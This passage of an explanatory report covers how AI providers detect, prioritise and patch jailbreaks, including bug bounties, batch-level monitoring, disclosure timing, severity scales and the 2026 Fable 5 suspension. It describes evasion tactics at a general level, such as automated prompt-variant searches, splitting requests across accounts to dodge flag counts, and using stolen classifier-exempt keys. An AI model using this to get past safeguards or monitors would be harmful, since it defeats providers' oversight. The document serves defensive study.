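The size of the decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is uncertain. Franco used a different AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, and it may have been better at writing them. Fable 5 also returned an empty reply to 44 percent of the attempts, compared with 24 percent for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got an answer, the revising method succeeded 9.7 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1 percent on Fable 5.1, a much smaller gap than across all attempts. The other method, which rewrites a request once without seeing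 any reply, still succeeded far more often on Fable 5.1. Franco's tests also did not model the filters and monitoring that a provider may put around its models.

More encouragingly, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailMeter* that jailbreak success generally fell as models got newer, especially within the same family. They tested 11 methods on eight GPT models and four Llama models. But the paper describes a single set of 660 prompts, made by applying each method to 60 questions. If the researchers sent this same set to every model, the decline measures how well stored prompts survive, and an attacker who reran the methods on each new model might have done better. The finding would then be compatible with Franco's.

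### Graders and test conditions

Differences between graders can be larger than the effect of an update. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) graded the same kind of attack in two ways. A keyword-based grader put the attack's success rate at 96.0 percent, while a language model with more detailed instructions put it at 2.7 percent. If a provider had used the first grader before a patch and the second after it, the patch would have looked highly effective even if it had done nothing.

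How accurate a grader appears depends partly on the test cases. In Chu and colleagues' own check, their grader agreed with human judges on 95 percent of 640 responses. Huang and colleagues later tested the same grading approach on 330 responses that excluded obvious refusals. It identified nearly all the real successes but also counted about nine in ten of the failures as successes. Their test was harder, and they ran the grader on a smaller model, so it may have performed better in the original study.

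If the grader had this weakness in the biweekly tests too, it would have been good at detecting when GPT-3.5 began to refuse, but would often have missed when harmful answers became vague or useless. The sharp drop for hand-written prompts would probably still be real, but the methods that appeared stable might have been getting less useful answers than before.

Using the same grader throughout removes one source of error, but the rest of the test has to stay the same too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that the effects of choices made in running an evaluation can be hard to separate from real differences in a system's resistance. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested three attacks on seven models, changing each model's operating state while keeping the attack the same. In 18 of the 21 combinations, the attack succeeded more often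 in at least one other state than in the default state. Some of these increases could be due to chance, because taking the highest result from several states makes an increase more likely. But the paper reports that many of the increases were large, so a bypass that fails in the default state may still work in another.

The model can also change without the tester knowing. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI emails users about some updates but makes others without notice. Chu and colleagues saw small changes in GPT-3.5's results even after the February switch, and thought minor updates might be responsible. Chance could also explain these changes, since each test used only 160 questions. A provider knows when it updated its own model, so if it records the exact version and date of every test, it can distinguish between these explanations much more easily than an outside researcher can.

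## Finding out that a bypass exists

A provider can learn of a bypass from users, from researchers it pays, from outside testers, from the forums and markets where attackers trade, or from its own traffic. Some of these sources are more productive than others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers what the company had learned since May 2025 about jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. The ones it knew of came from its bug bounty and from outside red-teamers. Its searches of forums and markets found no universal jailbreaks, and it no longer prioritized monitoring its logs for them. Other topics may differ, because Anthropic's main bounty paid people specifically to look for this kind of jailbreak.

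### Reports from users and researchers

The cheapest way for a provider to learn of a bypass is from someone who comes across it and reports it. Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks by email, and users can also report harmful answers from inside its products. These reports can cover any topic, including those without a bounty. But they depend on someone noticing the problem and wanting it fixed, and people who use a bypass to get prohibited answers have no reason to report it.

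Many AI companies make it difficult to report a jailbreak. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36 percent offered no channel for reporting a flaw and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Someone who finds a jailbreak may therefore have to guess whether the company wants to hear about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks even to the leading developers.

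A provider can also hear of a bypass indirectly and at first lack the details it needs to reproduce it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had shared a possible jailbreak with the government, which had described it to Anthropic only orally. Anthropic then found a written report that it believed was the basis for the order, and judged the bypass to be narrow and its results minor.

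### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws. In February 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $45,000 for each novel universal jailbreak of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access to a model, which they may use only to try to get answers to eight test questions that the classifiers would normally block. Software grades how informative the answers are. Partial successes earn smaller sums, which keeps people interested even though few will win the top reward. The programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* listed the top reward as $35,000 in May 2026.

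The free access also lets Anthropic watch the participants' attempts and train on them, so it learns from failed and partly successful attacks that nobody would have bothered to report.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions, from a new chat and without setting off moderation. In July, OpenAI turned this into a continuing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, starting with GPT-5.6 as the main target.

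Cybersecurity has had less attention. When the US lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would start a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in the model. HackerOne also hosts Anthropic's biology bounty. The cyber programme is now open, so security researchers can report a finding like the one in June directly to Anthropic, which reviews submissions.

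The big general bounties mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, excludes them apart from occasional private campaigns on particular harms. It does accept reports of ways around OpenAI's bans and its controls on automated use, both of which can hinder people running automated jailbreak software. Google's bounty for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, also excludes jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google does not think a bounty is the right way to handle problems with content and that it asks researchers to use the reporting function in its products instead. Google has a point, since a bounty for every narrow jailbreak could mean paying repeatedly for rewordings of the same trick. But researchers have less reason to spend weeks on a bypass if they won't be paid for reporting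 it.

Bounties miss the jailbreaks they don't pay for, which include most narrow jailbreaks and jailbreaks on most topics. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also sell it to a buyer who offers more than the bounty. Anthropic watches for black-market sales of jailbreaks partly to check whether prices there are higher than what it pays.

Providers can also do much of this searching themselves. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated red team with the bounties it had run between April and September. The test used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, making 24 combinations. The automated red team beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

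The bounty is still useful after this result, which compares only the best attack on each question, because people may find kinds of bypass that the software never tries. The result also suggests that attackers with good software could search much faster than the bounty hunters did, although they would have to pay for access and avoid account bans.

### Outside testers

Providers also invite government institutes and specialist firms to attack their systems. One of the most active is the UK's AI Security Institute. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, reported that the institute's red team had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. For some models, though, the time this took had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

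Testers find more when the provider gives them more access than a customer gets. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the Institute's tests of the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the Institute versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors for harmful content. With such a model, a tester can study the classifiers without first getting past the refusal training. The Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers.

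Outside tests are limited in time, and many take place before launch. According to Anthropic's statement on the June order, the US government, the Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but the reported narrow jailbreak led to the model's suspension less than a month after launch. This did not contradict the test results, since Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely, but it showed that the tests could not replace the reports that come in once many more people are using a model.

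### Forums and markets

Threat intelligence is information about what attackers are doing. Anthropic pays specialist companies to search parts of the internet that ordinary search engines do not cover. They look for published universal jailbreaks relevant to chemical and biological weapons, markets that sell jailbreaks, and leaked API keys. Keys from customers whom Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers matter most, because a thief who has one does not need a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's own investigators also take leads from partner organisations and public sources.

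Forum searches can show that attackers already have a bypass, which a bounty report cannot. They could catch, for example, the tutorial that the criminal known as Trim posted on a Russian-language forum. But sellers exaggerate, so a provider has to obtain the method and try it before it knows whether there is anything to patch.

Threat intelligence works badly when attackers keep quiet. Anthropic acknowledges that its searchers' failure to find universal jailbreaks in private spaces might mean that none were there, or that the searchers had not got into the right spaces. Suppose that three jailbreaks are on sale, each in a different private group, and that the searchers have a 30 percent chance of getting into any one group. If those chances are independent, the probability that they find none of the three is

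0.7<sup>3</sup> = 34 percent.

If a provider searches the market and finds no bypass for sale, that is only weak evidence that none is being sold, unless the provider has some idea of how much of the market its searchers can see.

### Batch-level monitoring

A provider's own traffic is the only source of information about bypasses that does not depend on an attacker telling someone. In batch-level monitoring, the provider stores requests, answers and classifier flags for a while, groups them by account and by similarity, and investigates the groups that look suspicious. If an investigation finds a bypass, the provider puts its text into the patch cycle.

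Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of software that sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt to find one that works. This search may not be apparent from a single variation, which can look like an odd but harmless request.

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack they had built at the AI Security Institute beat leading providers' classifiers but set off many flags during development. The providers had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans. On ordinary accounts, so many flags would probably have led to a ban, according to the Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The Institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop attacks of this type, and recommends adding batch-level monitoring.

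This kind of monitoring is better at catching the search for a bypass than its use. A finished bypass gets past the classifiers, so an attacker who got it from someone else may set off few or no flags. The provider then has to rely on slower classifiers that reread stored conversations, or on noticing that several unrelated accounts are sending the same unusual text.

### How often innocent accounts look suspicious

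Suppose a provider has a million accounts, each sending 200 harmless requests a day, and its classifier flags 0.1 percent of those requests. That makes 200,000 false flags a day, far too many for people to read, so the provider investigates only accounts with at least five flags in a day.

If every request had the same small chance of a false flag, independently of the others, the expected number of innocent accounts with at least *k* flags would be

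1,000,000 × Σ C(200, *j*) × 0.001<sup>*j*</sup> × 0.999<sup>200 − *j*</sup>, summed from *j* = *k* to 200,

where C(200, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* requests out of 200. For *k* = 5 this comes to about two accounts a day, which one investigator could handle before lunch.

Real flags are not independent, because they depend on what each person does. In the hospital kitchen, the cook who makes sweet potato soup for every ward would set off the dessert filter repeatedly, while the cook who grills fish never would. At an AI provider, the users repeatedly flagged by mistake are virologists, security professionals and companies whose software sends the same misread phrase with every request.

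Suppose that 1,000 of the million accounts belong to such users and that the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of their requests. Everyone else gets slightly fewer flags than before, so the overall rate is still 0.1 percent. The table gives the expected number of innocent accounts that reach each threshold in a day.

| Flags in one day | If flags are independent | If 1,000 accounts attract more flags |
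|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 181,000 | 179,000 |
| 3 or more | 1,130 | 1,840 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 373 |
| 10 or more | almost none | 7 |

The provider's overall false positive rate is the same in both columns, but the number of innocent accounts to investigate rises from 2 a day to 373. If 20 real attackers also reached five flags, only about one in twenty of the accounts it investigated would belong to an attacker. Most of the innocent accounts would belong to the same people every day, so the provider can partly solve the problem by verifying who these users are once and then interpreting their flags differently.

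Attackers can also divide their work among many accounts, so the provider has to look for connections between accounts as well as count flags on each one. This can also make innocent users look suspicious. For example, thousands of customers of the same app may send nearly identical requests because the app wrote most of the text.

### Whether monitoring is worth the effort

In the month that the Institute recommended batch-level monitoring, Anthropic disclosed that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, which means reviewing stored traffic after the model has answered. Anthropic had not found offline monitoring "actionable enough to prioritize".

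The two positions are closer than they sound. Offline monitoring is broader than the batch-level monitoring the Institute wants, because it also includes rereading single conversations with a better classifier. Anthropic was also writing only about chemical and biological weapons, where its bounty was already supplying jailbreaks. The Institute had in mind automated attacks that trigger many flags, which should be among the easiest patterns to spot. Anthropic gave no further explanation. One possible reason is the problem in the table. A list of several hundred accounts is hard to act on when most of them belong to legitimate scientists.

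Anthropic has since relied much more on stored traffic. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all their prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers with whom it had previously agreed to keep nothing. In its statement on the government order, Anthropic defended this as a costly policy that let it "research and mitigate jailbreaks". In its July account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, it listed offline monitoring as one of the layers.

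Anthropic also aims to have, by 1 January 2027, a system that investigates attacks across many users and interactions with little or no human involvement, beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. If such a system could sort through 373 accounts in an hour, the list would be much easier to act on. But the system would make its own mistakes, and a virologist could lose their account because of a wrong conclusion.

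In practice, Anthropic has moved towards the Institute's view, at least for its most capable models and for cyberattacks. It has not said that stored traffic now reveals many jailbreaks for biological weapons, the use it played down in February. The most useful evidence would be a count of the bypasses a provider first learned about from its logs, compared with the counts from its bounty and its outside testers.

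### The privacy cost

A provider has to store requests to compare them over time, and people put confidential things into chatbots. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, but only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it longer.

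These limits reduce the risk but don't remove it. Anything a provider stores may be stolen or demanded by a court. The consulting firm Forrester warned customers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. The burden is also uneven, because among innocent people, those who work on sensitive subjects are the most likely to have their conversations opened by reviewers.

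Some organisations could not accept the policy at all. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, reports that many customers in regulated industries found it hard to use models that came with data retention. Some must follow strict rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports. A company that lets another firm hold its data may also have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts.

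OpenAI took a different approach. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had announced a technique meant to let businesses use its most advanced models without OpenAI retaining their data. Under the system described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), customers keep the content on their own systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only they hold. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start rolling it out in September.

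Anthropic announced its own version two weeks later. Customers will be able to store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software will analyse a moving window of it and alert the customer's staff. Until this is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models for their internal business applications with no data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still check that traffic, but nobody can search it afterwards for patterns.

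Both designs protect privacy much better than a central store does, but they may make patching harder. A provider that receives only an alert does not have the prompt, which it needs to reproduce the bypass and train against it. OpenAI lets customers share the relevant text. An honest customer whose API key has been stolen would probably share it, but a customer who is the attacker would not. Providers that adopt these designs will therefore depend more on bounties and outside testers for working examples.

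### Telling other providers

A bypass found on one company's model may work on another's. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), which covers the disclosure of security flaws, describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than bugs in a single vendor's product. Whoever finds one therefore has to decide whom to tell and when.

A reasonable rule is to warn every provider whose models are likely to be vulnerable, well before publishing. The Institute shared the results of its automated attack with Anthropic and OpenAI in advance, and both developed defences against it. The Institute then published a description of the attack but withheld some of the details, the code and the text of the attacks. There is less reason to tell other providers about a narrow bypass that exploits one company's filter rule, because they would have nothing to fix and each additional recipient could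 leak it.

Bounty agreements can stop someone who finds a jailbreak from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak they find without its consent, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy keeps working bypasses away from attackers, but it means that the company running the bounty has to permit the warning or pass it on itself. It could do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which according to Anthropic announced plans in 2026 to share information with organisations beyond its members. Bounty terms could also allow finders to notify other affected providers in confidence.

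The timing of disclosure affects how long customers are exposed. Suppose a finder discovers a bypass that works on models from two companies, and no attacker has it yet. The first company needs 10 days to fix it and the second needs 20. If the finder tells both at once and publishes on day 20, publication exposes neither company's customers. If the finder tells only the first and publishes when its fix is ready on day 10, the second company learns of the bypass at the same time as attackers, and its customers are exposed for 20 days, until day 30. If the finder publishes on day 0 without telling either company first, the first company's customers are exposed for 10 days and the second's for 20.

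The calculation changes if attackers already have the bypass, because they can keep using it until it is patched, even if the finder stays silent. Suppose they have been using it for 40 days when the finder reports it, and the provider would take another 20 to patch it. If publication five days after the report embarrasses the provider into finishing by day 10, attackers have the bypass for 50 days instead of 60. But for five of those days, anybody who can read the publication has it too, instead of only the few who had it before. Early publication is easiest to justify when a bypass is already circulating widely, because it then gives few new people access. A finder seldom knows how widely a bypass is circulating, but the provider may know from its logs or threat intelligence, so the two have good reason to talk before either goes public.

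A finder can also announce that a bypass exists, and which products it affects, without revealing how it works. Customers can then take precautions, and the provider comes under some pressure to act. Publishing a full description is riskier, even after the fix, because a method often still works after the prompts it produced are blocked. Before publishing, the finder should check that the patch also stops new prompts made by the same method.

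## Deciding which bypass to fix first

A provider that collects bypasses from all these sources will have more than it can fix at once. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for flaws in AI models, receives hundreds of submissions a month and uses a scoring system to sort them.

Fixes also take up engineers' time and can make the product worse for honest users. Suppose a coding assistant handles 10 million harmless requests a day, and a retrained classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.1 percent of them. The fix then interrupts legitimate work 10,000 more times every day the classifier is in use. If the bypass only produced answers that anyone could find in a textbook, the fix does more harm than the bypass did.

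In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed some of the factors that determine how and how soon it responds to a jailbreak. It considers whether the jailbreak is widely known, how many requests it works on, and how well the model still performs under it. It also considers the resources a response would take and the effect on legitimate users. The list has no scores or weights, so two people could apply it to the same jailbreak and disagree about its urgency.

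### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a system for scoring jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted defenders early access to its most capable cyber models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

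The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if good answers come mixed with bad ones, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell them apart.
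- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

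A jailbreak could help experts a great deal and still be very hard to operate, because capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models.

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Adding makes sense if the levels rise exponentially. For example, if one more point on any axis makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous, one more point on each of two axes makes it nine times as dangerous, so adding points amounts to multiplying the danger.

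With a simple total, though, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still collect points for being public and easy to use. The draft avoids this by rating any jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 as CJS-0, without scoring it further. A 0 for discoverability does not stop the scoring, which is sensible because a secret technique can leak.

Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The jailbreak may also have no near-term fix, or it may be much more dangerous when combined with other jailbreaks that are still open.

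The rule makes it harder for a company to downplay an embarrassing finding once somebody has scored it, but the company can still give it low scores on the axes in the first place. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are, set the timelines for fixes on their own, and do not guarantee any action. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers before release, so he has seen these disputes from the testers' side.

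In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak's score can change even if the jailbreak doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell when the flaw became public in December 2021, and no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would have a capability gain of 0 and be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

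The baseline moved sharply in 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anybody can download and that can build complete software exploits with no human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found the model unusually capable at cyber tasks for one with published weights. A jailbreak that got this kind of help from Claude would have scored higher for capability gain in June than in October.

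Bypasses tend to become easier to find over time, because techniques leak and researchers publish them. A provider should therefore record each score's date and the tools it used as the baseline, and rescore its open bypasses as time passes or those tools change.

Measuring against a baseline also creates a collective problem. Suppose ten companies' models all have bypasses that give the same dangerous help. Each company can truthfully say that attackers could get the help from the other nine. If every company scores its own bypass as 0 for that reason, none of them will fix it. A provider that uses the scale has to decide whether a rival's model that answers only after a jailbreak counts as an available tool.

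The model that is cheapest to jailbreak would then set the baseline for everyone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, compared what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

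Anthropic's Risk Report offers a way to avoid this problem, though Anthropic uses it to judge its overall risk, not to score individual jailbreaks. The report estimates the risk Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose, and separately the risk if every company had models and safeguards like Anthropic's. A provider could score each bypass both ways. A low score on the first measure and a high score on the second would show that the low score depended on other companies' weaknesses.

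0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on more models and more vendors' products. This makes sense for an organisation that takes reports about many companies, since a technique that works on ten models needs ten fixes. Anthropic's four axes don't include the number of affected models, so a body that coordinates fixes across the industry would need to add it.

### The CNAS axes and the government's role

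CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. They overlap with Anthropic's, but each set includes something the other lacks.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the output is, compared with what is already available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests the jailbreak works on | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within and across domains |
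| How many people can get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work it takes to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long task | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for only one reply is much less helpful to someone who wants an AI agent to work through an attack over many hours. But a low score for depth may mean only that the finder stopped before extending the jailbreak. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single replies within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days.

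On diffusion, CNAS distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a finished prompt. Anyone can copy a prompt, but someone who reads a description of a technique still has to work out how to use it. Anthropic's draft would probably cover some of this difference under ease of weaponization.

CNAS does not give numerical scores or a formula for combining its axes, but it wants a government body to make the assessment. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also run a standing process for collecting jailbreak reports, reproducing the jailbreaks and variants of them, testing these on models from across the industry, and assessing their severity. Through the same process, they would share information within the government and decide what to make public.

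The response would then depend on the severity, ranging from patching the jailbreak to restricting the model to verified users or shutting off public access. The government could also help likely victims. For example, if a jailbreak made it easier to attack a certain kind of system, officials could help the owners secure those systems. A provider cannot do this alone, and this help matters most when the jailbreak has no quick fix.

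This process would make severity decisions less dependent on the company whose product is at fault. It would also put working jailbreaks in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves. Government assessors would need to reproduce jailbreaks quickly, or the process would delay urgent fixes.

### Whether short-lived bypasses matter less

Neither set of axes measures how long a bypass keeps working, which Anthropic's Risk Report argues matters a great deal for biological weapons. Making one is a complex process that Anthropic expects to take months, and a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers spread over weeks or longer. Anthropic is therefore most concerned about jailbreaks that work on any question in the domain and leave the model's answers accurate and detailed. A jailbreak that works only briefly, or makes the model less capable, would probably leave the attacker unable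 to finish the weapon.

The argument about degraded answers is stronger than it first appears, because errors compound. Suppose a project has 40 steps, each of which needs a correct answer, and the attacker cannot recognise a wrong one. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through the whole project is

0.99<sup>40</sup> = 67 percent

when the model is right 99 percent of the time, and

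0.90<sup>40</sup> = 1.5 percent

when a jailbreak has reduced this to 90 percent. For a task with only one step, the same jailbreak reduces the chance of success only from 99 to 90 percent. Real attackers can catch some errors by testing their work, so the difference for long projects would be smaller than this, but it would still favour the defender.

The argument is weaker if an attacker can get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out with no further help, which Anthropic acknowledges is possible. Anthropic is not confident about this, but expects that someone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing assistance. If it is wrong, Anthropic says, its classifiers still try to block short requests, and many jailbreaks seem to degrade the model's answers, often severely. But the evidence for this degradation comes from limited testing, and Anthropic says it would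 be less confident in its safeguards if one session were enough.

Cyberattacks are a clearer exception. An attacker who gets one working exploit can save it and use it after the provider has blocked the jailbreak. The exploit stops working only when the vulnerable software's makers fix the flaw and customers install the update. Patching the model protects against the next request, but someone also has to tell the makers about the flaw. Anthropic's draft scale allows for this by letting assessors raise the level for a single severe output.

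AI agents also make session length a poor guide to how much help an attacker gets. When a model can build a complete exploit by itself, a jailbreak that works for one afternoon may be enough to complete a project that would once have taken a team much longer.

Another objection, which also applies to biological weapons, is that an attacker needs continuous access to the model, but not necessarily through the same bypass. If one bypass stops working after a week and the attacker has another ready, the patch causes only a short interruption. Anthropic's partial answer is that its extensive red-teaming has found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, and many of them exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a single patch might disable several of them.

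Giving short-lived bypasses lower priority is reasonable when an attacker needs repeated advice over a long project, but not when one good answer is enough to do the damage. A provider should work out how much help a given kind of misuse requires before it lowers a bypass's priority on these grounds.

### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a bypass was, and the disagreement took one of the world's most capable models offline for almost three weeks.

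Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model. Anthropic said it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests.

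Claims of jailbreaks appeared almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what looked like prohibited answers. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said the hacker had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses.

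A different report led to the suspension. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to CNAS, officials heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access to the model.

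On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received the export control order barring foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

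The government said little publicly about why it considered the bypass serious. CNAS quotes the administration as saying the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The source's credibility is a reason to believe the bypass worked, but it isn't evidence of how much harm an attacker could do with it.

Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed identified only a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. It also objected to the government's apparent standard of recalling a model because of one narrow jailbreak. Every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so Anthropic argued that this standard would essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new models.

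Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified. All eight other models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

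This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers might have stopped once they had shown that the bypass worked, without trying it on harder targets. Anthropic stated that the technique did not expose any of the model's unique abilities, but the comparison it published covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. A more convincing test would be whether the same technique gets Fable 5 to complete tasks that weaker models fail. An official who had seen only the report would have had some reason for caution.

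Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model might still give some information, though Anthropic thought it wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also produced more false positives, so fixing a bypass that Anthropic thought had barely mattered made the model less useful to honest programmers.

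CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were extraordinarily strong. If the original safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have done more to end the dispute than to reduce the risk.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent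 testing.

If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass would probably be CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things and capability gain would be 0. Agreeing on the scale beforehand would have narrowed the argument to whether the technique let anyone do something that other tools could not, which both sides could test. It would not have settled whether Anthropic's account was right.

Anthropic published its scale only after this dispute. One axis, capability gain, can end the scoring, and Anthropic had argued that the bypass was harmless on that axis. Capability gain is still sensible to measure, since an urgent fix benefits nobody if it denies attackers what a free tool will give them. But Anthropic's interest in the result is a good reason for other companies, independent researchers and governments to help set the rules.

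### What a severity score leaves out

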